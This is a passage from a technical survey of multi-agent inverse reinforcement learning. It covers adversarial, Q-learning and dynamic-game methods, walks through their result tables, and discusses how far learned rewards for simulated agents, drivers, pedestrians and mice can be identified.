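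The level of $f_1$ is less informative. It is 0.41 higher when both players hunt stag than when both hunt hare, although player 1's true payoffs differ by 2. The demonstrations don't determine this difference in $f_1$, because both players' actions change between the two outcomes, and its value here depends on the learned policies.

In the printed algorithm, each discriminator takes as input the state, the next state and only its own agent's action. In the one-shot stag hunt, it would learn only that the players choose hare more often, and $f$ would favour hare by 0.81 whatever the partner did. Leaving out the other agents' actions matters less over many steps, since the state usually includes their positions.

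### Separating the reward from the shaping term

An advantage depends on the dynamics and the other agents' policies, so it is a poor substitute for a reward. Following the single-agent method, Yu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f_i=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

This has the form of potential-based shaping. If $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, then $f$ is the advantage, at least when the next state is certain. $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$.

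But a good fit doesn't guarantee this split, because setting $g$ to the advantage and $h$ to zero gives the same $f$ and classifies equally well. The split works when $g$ can't imitate a shaping term. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the single-agent result that the method identifies the reward up to a constant if both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. This result doesn't cover the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, which lets $g$ depend on the action.

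Restricting $g$ to what each agent observes causes a new problem in games. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) give an example in which a speaker who can't move tells a listener which of three landmarks to approach. The speaker observes only the target's colour, which never changes during an episode. Its message appears in the listener's next observation but not in its own, so a discriminator without access to the speaker's actions can't distinguish a correct message from a wrong one. A centralised discriminator that takes all agents' observations as input avoids this, but in their experiments centralised discriminators learned much more slowly when there were many agents. They did not develop a reward that is both scalable and robust, leaving that for future work.

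### The training loop and its imitation-learning rival

Training starts from policies that copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policies together to generate new trajectories. It samples batches of state-action pairs from these trajectories and from the demonstrations, and updates each agent's discriminator to better distinguish the two. It then updates each policy by reinforcement learning, using either $g_i$ or the discriminator's full signal as the reward. The rounds repeat until the policies stop changing, and the algorithm returns the policies and the reward networks $g_i$.

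In the main alternative, *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) use the same loop to copy the experts' behaviour without recovering their rewards. They start from Nash equilibrium and compare each expert's policy with alternatives while the other experts keep theirs fixed. They show that, with suitable penalties on the rewards and assuming the inferred rewards have only one equilibrium, inferring the rewards and then solving the game amounts to matching occupancy. Each learned policy should visit states and take actions as often as its expert does when the other experts are present.

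The learner has only recordings of the experts and can't play alongside them, so Song and colleagues match the frequencies that arise when all agents follow their learned policies. They prove that the experts' policies are still the best solution without the entropy term.

Their discriminators are ordinary classifiers, without the $\exp(f)/(\exp(f)+q)$ structure. Once the policies match the experts, the discriminators can't tell them apart and output one half for every state and action, so a reward computed from that output is constant. The structured discriminator also outputs one half at that point, but its $f$ still equals $\log q$, which varies across actions.

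Song and colleagues used knowledge of the game to choose the discriminator, with one shared by cooperative agents, separate ones for agents with mixed motives, and a special version for zero-sum games. In a task where a speaker guides a listener, the shared version reached expert performance with 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning fell well short with 400. They also trained two-legged walkers to carry a plank over bumpy ground, using ten demonstrations recorded on flat ground with heavier weights. The imitators failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for behavioural cloning. The imitators could practise on the bumpy ground, so this result shows the benefit of that practice more than the quality of any reward. Researchers still use the approach when they only need realistic behaviour, as *DecompGAIL* (2025) does for simulated traffic.

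### The 2019 experiments

Yu and colleagues compared the two methods in small simulated worlds where agents move as particles. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. Cooperative communication is the task with a speaker and a listener. In keep-away, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary, which doesn't know the target, tries to push it off course. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps.

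The table gives average returns and their spread across random seeds. In the last row, the expert agent faces a learned adversary, so a lower return means a better adversary.

| Test | Expert | Imitation only | Adversarial inverse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −43.2 ± 2.7 | −52.8 ± 3.0 | −47.5 ± 2.5 |
| Communication | −12.71 ± 1.61 | −12.81 ± 1.60 | −12.73 ± 1.56 |
| Keep-away, learned agent | −6.80 ± 0.32 | −6.98 ± 0.31 | −6.79 ± 0.31 |
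| Keep-away, learned adversary | −6.80 ± 0.32 | −6.92 ± 0.30 | −7.37 ± 0.31 |

The inverse method has the better average in all four rows, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it is consistently better. But the ranges for the two learning methods overlap in every row, and their averages in communication are almost the same. Agents acting at random scored −391 in navigation, so both methods closed at least 97% of the gap between random and expert scores on that task.

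The difference is larger for the learned rewards. Yu and colleagues measured how closely these followed the true rewards, using Pearson's correlation for linear agreement and Spearman's for agreement in ranking. The figures for the cooperative tasks come from their full table, and those for keep-away are averages over the two agents.

| Task | Measure | Imitation only | Adversarial inverse method |
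|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pearson | 0.556 ± 0.081 | 0.882 ± 0.028 |
| Navigation | Spearman | 0.792 ± 0.085 | 0.934 ± 0.015 |
| Communication | Pearson | 0.612 ± 0.093 | 0.848 ± 0.099 |
| Communication | Spearman | 0.879 ± 0.059 | 0.936 ± 0.080 |
| Keep-away | Pearson | 0.445 | 0.694 |
| Keep-away | Spearman | 0.538 | 0.721 |

The ranges overlap only for Spearman's correlation in the communication task. However, they describe the spread across the two or three agents in a game, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. In navigation, the imitation method's correlation started high and fell sharply during training, as one would expect if its discriminators were becoming uninformative.

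The experiments don't test the equilibrium concept behind the method. Yu and colleagues trained the experts on the true rewards with the same kind of algorithm that Song and colleagues used, which gives each agent a separate policy. Within a step, the experts therefore choose independently given what they observe, whereas the LSBRE requires them to respond to each other's current actions. This mismatch probably did little harm here, because one agent's movement in a single short step hardly changes what is best for another. In a one-shot stag hunt, it removes the partner's action from the inferred rewards.

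### What a correlation on visited states can show

A learned reward can correlate highly with the true one and still be wrong in rare situations, because common situations dominate the average. Suppose each of two players independently hunts stag 19.6% of the time, and a method recovers player 1's payoffs exactly except that it gives her 2 for hunting stag together when the true value is 4. The learned payoffs have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, higher than any Pearson figure in the table. But they imply that she prefers hare by 1 when her partner hunts stag, when she actually prefers stag by 1. Both players hunt stag in only 4% of rounds, so the error barely affects the correlation. It would matter a great deal if she were paired with someone who reliably hunts stag.

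A low correlation doesn't prove that the reward is bad, since shaping alone can lower it. Jeon and colleagues found that agents could learn expert behaviour from rewards that had a low correlation with the true ones. They could not reproduce the correlations from 2019 in their own implementation, which they say may be due to differences in the code.

Instead, they tested the reward by discarding the learned policies, keeping only $g$, and training new agents on it from scratch. They scored each new agent from 0 for random play to 1 for the expert, and averaged over agents. In the small particle worlds, all the methods had produced similar policies during the original training, but the two inverse methods with separate discriminators did best after retraining. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests how agents behave when trained on the reward. The new agents still play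 the original game in the original roles, so retraining can't reveal errors that appear only when the game or the partners change.

Their main contribution was a faster algorithm that reuses old experience and has the agents share one network for estimating values. An attention mechanism in this network learns which other agents matter. They tested the algorithm with 8, 12 and 16 agents, half of them rovers that must reach a destination and half towers that guide the rovers by radio. Agents retrained on rewards from this algorithm did better than agents retrained on rewards from the method of Yu and colleagues, at every group size and with 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Results worsened as the number of agents grew.

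### One reward function for many drivers

On a motorway the number of agents keeps changing and each driver appears only briefly, so learning a separate reward network for each one isn't practical. *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* (Gruver, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses one reward function for all agents, $r(s,a\mid z_i)$, in which a latent variable $z_i$ represents what is particular to agent $i$. Another network estimates $z_i$ from the agent's trajectory. The discriminator and the policy both receive $z_i$ as an input, and an extra term in the training objective rewards the policy for reconstructing the trajectory from it. Because the reward function is shared, data on thousands of other drivers can help in inferring the reward of a driver seen for only a few seconds.

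The experiments applied the method to recordings of cars on German highways and of aircraft near airports, so the behaviour came from people rather than simulated experts. The table gives the distance in metres between the generated and real trajectories.

| Data | Measure | Without latent variable | With latent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Average distance | 5.03 | 4.93 |
| Highway | Final distance | 5.68 | 5.61 |
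| Aircraft | Average distance | 670 | 596 |
| Aircraft | Final distance | 808 | 785 |

The latent variable reduced the average distance by 2% for cars and 11% for aircraft. Nobody knows the true rewards of these drivers and pilots, so Gruver and colleagues could only plot the learned reward around a car and judge whether it looked sensible. One plot seemed to reflect a wish to change lanes. The latent variable could also stand for things other than goals. A driver who brakes early may dislike risk, have slow reactions or expect the car ahead to stop, and any of these could produce the same $z_i$.

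### Learning values directly

Adversarial training is often slow and unstable, because the policies and the discriminators keep changing in response to each other. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, remove the discriminator. For each agent they learn a marginalised critic, a network that estimates the value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others do:

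$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big).$$

The critic determines the policy, so there is no separate policy network to train. Haynam and colleagues attribute this choice rule to Yu and colleagues, but because the average is inside the exponent, it is the quantal response rule rather than the LSBRE, in which agents respond to each other's current actions. The method therefore suits agents who choose independently.

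With the other agents' policies fixed, the critic is the soft $Q$ function of a single-agent problem. IQ-Learn, an existing method that fits such a function directly to demonstrations, can therefore be adapted to learn the critic. Subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ gives the implied reward, $\bar R_i(s,a_i)$, as in the work of Liao and colleagues.

Training raises this implied reward on the experts' actions and lowers the value of the states that the learned policies visit. The expectation covers everything the other agents might do, so the number of transitions needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the number of agents. Haynam and colleagues instead use only the next state that occurred. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, but expect it to matter little once the learned policies resemble the experts'.

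$\bar R_i$ is an average over the other agents' actions. To get a reward that depends on the joint action, Haynam and colleagues train another network whose average over those actions equals $\bar R_i$. Many functions have this average, so the choice among them depends on a regularisation term. In the stag hunt, the critic would determine how much better hare is on average, and the regulariser would determine how that difference is split between $d_S$ and $d_H$, as the minimum-norm rule did in the previous section.

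They tested the method in three simulated settings. Gems is a grid world with much the same conflict as the stag hunt. Each of two agents earns 1 for a gem of its own colour and 6 for a purple gem, but can collect purple gems only when both are standing on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks share a reward of 10 for each soup they deliver. In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection, and each gets 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision. The table gives average returns.

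| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Marginalised critics | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, critics see all actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Method of Yu and colleagues | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

The new method nearly matched the experts at the intersection, and it reached about 90% of their return in Gems and a little over half in Overcooked. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for IQ-Learn with critics that see all actions. In Gems, agents trained with that version of IQ-Learn went only for purple gems, while those with marginalised critics also picked up gems of their own colour on the way.

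The adversarial method did no better than behavioural cloning in any of the three settings, which is surprising because Yu and colleagues began training from a behavioural-cloning policy. Either the adversarial training moved away from a better starting policy, or the two implementations differed in an important way. Haynam and colleagues list the method's training time as 100,000 episodes in every setting, which looks more like a limit on training than the time it took to find a good policy. The comparison is good evidence that the adversarial method is hard to get working, but weaker evidence about how well it performs when it works.

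They also report that the learned rewards had between 3 and 300 times less error than the baselines. They measured error as the mean squared difference from the true rewards, which penalises differences in added constants, scale and shaping. Since behaviour alone can't determine all of these, some of the improvement may come from the regulariser and not from information in the demonstrations about the agents' preferences. In Gems, the experts had also received extra rewards for approaching purple gems, so they may not have been playing an equilibrium of the rewards used in the comparison.

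All the demonstrations came from simulated experts. Haynam and colleagues note that people may have biases that a softmax rule can't capture, and suggest modelling those biases while learning the rewards.

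## Continuous movement: vehicles, pedestrians and animals

Cars, pedestrians and mice choose from a continuous range of movements, so the softmax rule requires an integral over all possible actions. Computing an equilibrium requires this integral for every agent in every joint state. In *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021) make the problem manageable by solving a special class of games exactly and using those solutions to approximate the rest.

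Their equilibrium concept, entropic cost equilibrium, extends quantal response equilibrium to continuous games with many steps. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Let $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ be agent $i$'s expected total cost if it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, averaged over what the others do, with everyone following the equilibrium policies afterwards. Then

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp(-\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a_i))}{\int\exp(-\lambda\bar Q_i(s,a'))\,da'}.$$

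Mehr and colleagues allow each agent its own $\lambda$ but set them all to 1.

They also state that these policies are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game in which each agent gets a bonus for the entropy of its own policy. This claim needs an extra condition, because the bonus also covers the entropy of later choices, which $\bar Q_i$ leaves out. The two concepts agree if that entropy is the same in every state, as it is in their special class.

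### Quadratic costs and Gaussian policies

In that class, the next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions, plus Gaussian noise, and the costs are quadratic:

$$s'=As+\sum_jB_ja_j+\text{noise},\qquad c_i=\tfrac12\Big(s^\top W_is+\sum_ja_j^\top M_{ij}a_j\Big).$$

$W_i$ might penalise drifting out of a lane, and $M_{ii}$ penalises agent $i$'s own effort. (Linear terms, which represent targets away from zero, are left out here.)

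The solution works backwards from the last step. Suppose agent $i$'s expected future cost is a quadratic function of the next state, $\tfrac12s'^\top Z_is'$ plus a constant. Then $\bar Q_i$ is quadratic in $a_i$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. Averaging a quadratic cost over Gaussian actions gives another quadratic function of the state, so the same argument applies one step earlier. Each policy is therefore a Gaussian with mean $-K_is$ and covariance

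$$\Sigma_i=\frac1\lambda\big(M_{ii}+B_i^\top Z_iB_i\big)^{-1},$$

which is small in directions where errors are expensive. The matrices $K_i$ solve one linear system for all the agents together:

$$\big(M_{ii}+B_i^\top Z_iB_i\big)K_i+B_i^\top Z_i\sum_{j\ne i}B_jK_j=B_i^\top Z_iA.$$

The future-cost matrix for the step before is then

$$F^\top Z_iF+W_i+\sum_jK_j^\top M_{ij}K_j,\qquad F=A-\sum_jB_jK_j.$$

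With one agent, this is the Riccati recursion that engineers use to design controllers. With several, each agent's equation contains the others' $K_j$.

The parameter $\lambda$ affects only the covariance, so the average movement matches that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium however noisy the agents are. The solution is unique whenever the linear system can be inverted, which follows from the quadratic costs rather than the entropy bonus.

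For example, suppose two drivers both want to correct an error $x$ in the gap between their cars. (This example is an original calculation.) Driver $i$ changes the gap by $u_i$ and receives reward $-\tfrac12(wx'^2+mu_i^2)$, where $x'=x+u_1+u_2$ is the remaining error. If $w=m=1$ and $\lambda=1$, each driver corrects a third of the error on average, and the variance of $u_i$ is one half. An analyst can infer from the average correction that $w/m=1$ and, if she knows $\lambda$, from the variance that $w+m=2$. If she assumed that the other driver did nothing, she would wrongly infer that $w/m=\tfrac12$.

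### Nonlinear games and the cost weights

Car steering is nonlinear, and the cost of nearly hitting someone isn't quadratic. To handle such games, Mehr and colleagues start from a guess at everyone's trajectory. They linearise the dynamics around it, replace each cost with its second-order approximation, and solve the resulting game. They then simulate the true dynamics with the new average actions and repeat the process around the new trajectory until the trajectory stops changing. If a step would move the trajectory too far, they halve the step.

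The algorithm finds only a local equilibrium. When two cars meet on a narrow road, for example, they can pass on the left or the right, and the algorithm's starting guess determines which solution it returns. That solution may not be the one the recorded drivers chose.

To learn the costs, they assume that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c_i=w_i\cdot\phi_i$. They simulate the current equilibrium, average the features, and update

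$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\big(\bar\phi_i^{\text{demonstrated}}-\bar\phi_i^{\text{predicted}}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the single-agent update with the sign reversed, because the weights apply to costs. After updating one agent, the algorithm recomputes the equilibrium for everyone before moving to the next, because a change in one agent's costs changes how the others behave. With the other agents' policies fixed, the update follows the gradient of the likelihood. In the algorithm those policies do change, so convergence isn't guaranteed, as with the cyclic method that Ziebart and colleagues used in 2010.

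In its linear-quadratic test, the earlier paper *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimated each player's feedback law from the trajectories before fitting the weights. Mehr and colleagues don't need this step because they compute the policies from the current weights.

### Simulated agents and merging cars

Mehr and colleagues' first experiments used two or three simulated agents moving to their goals without colliding. The costs had three features: distance from a reference path, closeness to other agents, and effort. They generated 200 demonstrations with their own equilibrium solver, learned the feature weights, and simulated agents with the learned costs from new starting positions. The baseline fitted each agent separately and treated the others as obstacles.

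For each feature, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions under the learned and true costs, which is zero if the two match. With two agents, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for the inverse game and from 0.07 to 1.90 for the baseline. With three agents, the inverse game had the lower divergence in 15 of 18 comparisons. The new starting positions make this a mild test of transfer. But the same solver produced the demonstrations and all the test behaviour, so errors in its approximation would not show up. They also compared only behaviour, not the weights, although the true weights were known.

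For human data, they used 87 recordings of cars merging at one on-ramp in China, from the INTERACTION traffic dataset. The merging car and the car behind it were the players, and the car ahead was an obstacle. Each player had nine features covering progress, comfort and safety. For comparison, they fitted the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed car-following model, to the same data. Over five seconds, the inverse game's position error was about the same as this model's and clearly smaller than the single-agent baseline's. They don't report a separate test set. The table gives average speeds in metres per second and average distances in metres.

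| | Recorded | Inverse game | Intelligent driver model | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, merging car | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Speed, car behind | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance, merging car to car ahead | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance, merging car to car behind | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The inverse game was most accurate on both speeds and least accurate on both distances. Its worst error was 1.3 metres, in the distance between the two cars it models as players. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain.

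All of these results measure prediction accuracy against the recordings. The recordings don't include the drivers' true cost functions, so the experiment can't show whether the learned weights are right.

### What the features and the approximation contribute

Without the hand-chosen features, even unlimited driving data would leave the costs largely undetermined. Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, work out which quadratic costs produce a given Nash equilibrium when the costs may change at every step. With $n_x$ numbers describing the joint state and $n_u$ controls per player, each player's costs at each step must satisfy $n_u(n_x+1)$ linear equations in $n_x^2+n_x+n_u^2$ unknowns. For three cars with four state variables and two controls each, this gives 26 equations in 160 unknowns. Requiring a symmetric state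 matrix and a diagonal effort matrix still leaves 92 unknowns.

They prove that the estimation error shrinks as the number of recorded trajectories grows. However, they measure this error against the costs their procedure would select if it knew the policy exactly, which may differ from the players' true costs. The simulations likewise check whether the recovered costs reproduce the policy.

Keeping costs constant over time helps if the policy varies, because the same unknowns must then satisfy the equations from every step. In a game without a final step, though, the policy is constant too, so there is only one set of equations. *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games* (2023) shows that infinitely many such games can share an equilibrium. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther,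 Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of feasible costs in continuous time, including cases where larger movements are noisier, as human movements can be. Given the observed policies, each player's costs have a separate set of equations, so any feasible costs for one player can be combined with any feasible costs for another.

In the simulations of Mehr and colleagues, each agent's cost has three weights, whereas a general quadratic cost for three cars has 92. Most of the apparent identifiability therefore comes from the choice of features. If a driver keeps her distance because she dislikes sudden braking, and the features include closeness but not braking, the learned cost will penalize closeness instead.

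The local approximation also hides some of the ambiguity. It replaces a game that may have several equilibria with one that usually has a single equilibrium, and it uses only the slope and curvature of the costs near the simulated trajectories. If two cars never come within two metres of each other, a penalty that levels off at short distances and one that grows without limit could have the same slope and curvature at the distances that occur. Both would then fit equally well but predict very different behaviour in an emergency, so the prediction would depend on which formula the analyst chose.

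*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) combines a Nash solver with deep maximum-entropy learning and lets the cost weights depend on the state. State-dependent weights can improve the fit, but they bring back some of the ambiguity that fixed weights had removed.

### Separate dynamics and coupled rewards

A unique equilibrium doesn't have to come from a local approximation. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games*, guarantee one for a restricted class of games with discrete states and actions. Each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and the players interact only through their rewards:

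$$r_i=b_i+\sum_jC_{ij}\,y_j.$$

Here $y_j$ lists how often player $j$ takes each action in each of its states, with later visits discounted. The vector $b_i$ contains player $i$'s own preferences, and $C_{ij}$ describes how $y_j$ affects player $i$'s reward. A commuter with such a reward could avoid a road that is usually crowded, but she couldn't swerve around a car in front of her, because her policy depends only on her own state.

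In a soft-Bellman equilibrium, each player follows the soft Bellman equations for the reward that the others' frequencies create. Chen and colleagues have each player choose frequencies rather than policies, which makes each player's problem concave if $C_{ii}$ is negative semidefinite. An equilibrium then exists. It is unique if $C+C^\top$ is also negative semidefinite, where $C$ is the matrix that collects all the $C_{ij}$. With two players and no self-effects ($C_{ii}=0$), this condition means that whatever one player gains from the interaction, the other loses. The stag hunt has three quantal response equilibria at $\lambda=4$, so it cannot meet the condition.

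The inverse method looks for $b$ and $C$ whose equilibrium frequencies are as close as possible to the recorded ones. Each iteration solves for the equilibrium and differentiates the equilibrium equations to find how the frequencies respond to small changes in $b$ and $C$. It then updates $b$ and $C$ to reduce the mismatch and moves them back into a set of allowed parameters. Restricting this set to guarantee a unique equilibrium rules out stag-hunt preferences before the analyst sees any data.

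Chen and colleagues tested the method with two predators and one prey on a five-by-five grid, using 100 six-step trajectories generated by a trained policy. The squared error in the frequencies fell below 1, whereas a baseline with $C=0$ ended above 590 on average. They conclude that accounting for the coupling between players is important.

But the baseline should have been able to fit just as well. The vector $b$ has a separate entry for every state and action, and Cao and colleagues showed for single agents that such a reward can reproduce any policy that uses every action. The baseline's failure must therefore come from the search procedure or from restrictions on $b$. For the same reason, a good fit with coupling doesn't show that the players' rewards depend on each other. Chen and colleagues used no human data but suggest the INTERACTION recordings as a next step.

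### Pedestrians at a campus crossing

Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, apply the method of Mehr and colleagues to pedestrians. They assume constant velocity because nobody has an exact model of how a pedestrian moves. Under this assumption, when people walk in nearly straight lines, the approximate cost has almost no curvature, and the formula for the covariance of their actions breaks down numerically.

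To fix this, they add a correction to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. They say this gives up some of the agents' randomness to make the problem solvable, but the printed formula seems to increase the randomness, since a positive correction makes the variances larger. They chose the correction by trial and error and leave open how much it changes the predicted behaviour.

Chandra and colleagues collected a new dataset, Speedway, with a laser scanner at a busy university intersection. After cleaning, it contained 20 pedestrian tracks, five in each of four directions. They combined tracks from three directions at a time in every possible way, which gave 500 samples of three people. Unless all 20 people crossed at the same moment, many of these trios never met, so their tracks can't show how they responded to one another. The researchers also describe a 60–40 split of the data for evaluation.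 If they split the samples rather than the tracks, the same tracks appear in both parts.

The reward features were distance to the goal, distance to other people, and effort. The table gives the average and final distances, in metres, between predicted and real positions on Speedway for their method, the single-agent method and three of the neural-network predictors they tested.

| Method | Average error | Final error |
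|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Expert-Goals | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| HST | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Single-agent inverse reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Chandra and colleagues claim more than a twofold improvement over the single-agent method on this dataset, but in these figures the error falls by 35% on average and 25% at the end. The improvement is more than twofold only when the five older pedestrian datasets are included. On those five, the method was competitive with the neural networks but not the best.

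The study defines a walker's goal as the final state of the track, so the goal feature may give the method information about the endpoint it is supposed to predict. The study lists social context and the surroundings as missing from the model. It doesn't test the rewards separately from the predictions, so it gives no evidence about how much people really dislike crowding.

### Leaders and followers among mice

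The methods described so far need a model of the dynamics, and adversarial training needs an environment where the agents can practise. But researchers who study animals often have only recordings. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward for each agent from a fixed set of joint trajectories, without a simulator or a model of the dynamics.

The method assumes that the reward depends only on the state an agent arrives in, $r_i(s')=\Phi(s')\cdot w_i$. A neural network learns the features $\Phi$, which all agents share, and each agent has its own weights $w_i$. Another network estimates $\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$, the discounted total of future features after agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, averaged over what agent $i$ expects the others to do. These expectations are taken from the others' recorded behaviour. The value of the action is then $\bar\Psi_i\cdot w_i$, and the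 agent chooses among actions by a softmax over their values.

Training alternates between two objectives. The first raises the value of each recorded action relative to alternatives. The second makes $\bar\Psi_i$ consistent over time, so that its current value equals the features of the next state plus the discounted $\bar\Psi_i$ of the next recorded action. Both objectives need only the recordings.

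With continuous actions, this kind of training compares each movement with alternatives that the agent made at other moments. The resulting score measures how much more likely the movement is in the current state than overall, so a movement that an animal favours everywhere does not score higher for being common. The method nevertheless uses the scores as if the alternatives had been drawn uniformly, so the learned rewards could miss general habits.

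In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial method of Yu and colleagues and the marginalised critics of Haynam and colleagues. They used three two-agent games. In Spread, the agents cover two landmarks. In Push, one agent tries to keep the other from a target. Gems is a slightly changed version of the game Haynam and colleagues used. Each cell gives the average return and, in brackets, the Pearson correlation between learned and true rewards on held-out data.

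| Discrete actions | Expert | Adversarial | Marginalised critics | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −21.6 | −22.1 (0.64) | −28.1 (−0.14) | −21.8 (0.94) |
| Push, agent seeking the target | −7.23 | −7.89 (0.58) | −7.44 (0.00) | −7.32 (0.85) |
| Push, adversary | 0.72 | −0.04 (0.18) | 0.47 (0.08) | 0.59 (0.56) |
| Gems | 3.58 | 0.52 (0.23) | 2.59 (0.14) | 2.95 (0.71) |

MA-UITD performed best throughout. For the target-seeking agent in Push, the marginalised critics came closer to expert returns than the adversarial method did, although their rewards did not correlate with the true ones. Reward shaping could explain some of this mismatch, but the result still shows that good play proves little about the rewards that produced it.

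The experiments with continuous actions had no baselines, and their results were mixed. In Push, the learned adversary scored −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the expert. Pearson correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83, and Spearman correlations from 0.29 to 0.40. In Gems, the learned agents earned more than the experts (3.98 versus 3.34). The Gems demonstrations were an equal mixture of cooperative and competitive play, so they don't come from a single equilibrium.

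The animal data came from five pairs of mice that earned a reward only if both went to the same zone. Over time, one mouse in each pair became the leader and the other the follower. Because the problem would otherwise be severely underconstrained, Zhang and colleagues restricted the reward to three components: the mouse's own position, its partner's position, and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own position, while the followers' rose strongly when their partner was close. The difference between followers and leaders was statistically significant at one short distance ($P=0.026$).

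The paper doesn't compare these results with another method or report how well the rewards predict the mice's movements. It presents the rewards as compatible with the behaviour, not as the mice's true rewards. A mouse that follows its partner might value the partner's company, or it might have learned that following leads to food. In principle the method can distinguish these explanations because it takes future rewards into account, but only if its three components can represent where the food is and when the mice receive it.

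Part of the follower's reward map may be impossible to learn. If the leader ignores the follower, the follower can't affect where the leader goes, so the follower's movements don't show where it would prefer the leader to be. The training penalties and the form of the network then determine that part of the map.

Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that estimates for states the recordings don't cover depend largely on regularisation and the choice of network, and they advise caution until more data are available. In the mouse data, they mark the shortest distances between partners as sparsely sampled, so the followers' apparent preference for very close contact is one of the less certain findings.

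## Observing the same agents in changed games or with changed partners

Watching a mouse with only one partner shows how it responds to that partner, but not how it would respond to another. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) tested whether inferred rewards still work when the other players change. The researchers inferred rewards from play against one set of opponents, then had agents optimise those rewards against another.

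### Good play against familiar opponents

The method applies a single-agent algorithm to each player in turn while holding the others' behaviour fixed, so it does not need to compute an equilibrium. In a Markov game, the analyst must first estimate the other players' policies, for example by behavioural cloning.

The single-agent algorithm must satisfy utility matching, which means that any policy optimal for the inferred reward must earn within $\epsilon$ of what the demonstrator earns, whichever reward in the chosen class is the true one. This rules out the zero reward. Fu and colleagues prove that if this condition holds, the demonstrations are within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

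For one-shot games, they prove a stronger result. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium and each of $N$ players optimises its own inferred reward, no player can gain more than $2N\epsilon$ under the true rewards by deviating. The proof replaces the demonstrators with the learned policies one at a time, and each replacement changes a player's payoff by at most $\epsilon$. In a Markov game, a replacement can also change the states that the other players face, so the proof fails.

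Errors in the estimated policies weaken the guarantees further. If each policy is off by at most $c$ in any state, the error they allow grows by $2r_{\max}Nc/(1-\gamma)^2$ for $N$ players, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. With two players, a discount factor of 0.95 and a policy error of 1%, this comes to $16\,r_{\max}$. No policy can earn more than $20\,r_{\max}$, so the guarantees rule out very little.

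The method did better in practice than this suggests. In keep-away, the most any player could gain by deviating was 0.067 on average, compared with 0.033 for the adversarial imitation method of Song and colleagues, 0.032 for behavioural cloning and 41.3 for random play. Fu and colleagues regard the first three methods as roughly equal. But with their method, the agent seeking the target averaged a return of −6.50, compared with −3.84 for the expert, while the other two methods came within about 0.1 of the expert.

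### What the inferred rewards got wrong

The next game was a version of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they both go straight and crash. In the demonstrations, player 1 always swerves and player 2 always goes straight, which is a Nash equilibrium. The method gave player 1 a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and gave player 2 −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight.

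These rewards reproduce the demonstrations exactly, but in the inferred game neither driver cares what the other does. If player 1 met someone who always swerves, she would do better to go straight, but under her inferred reward she would keep swerving. Two drivers who both had player 2's inferred reward would crash.

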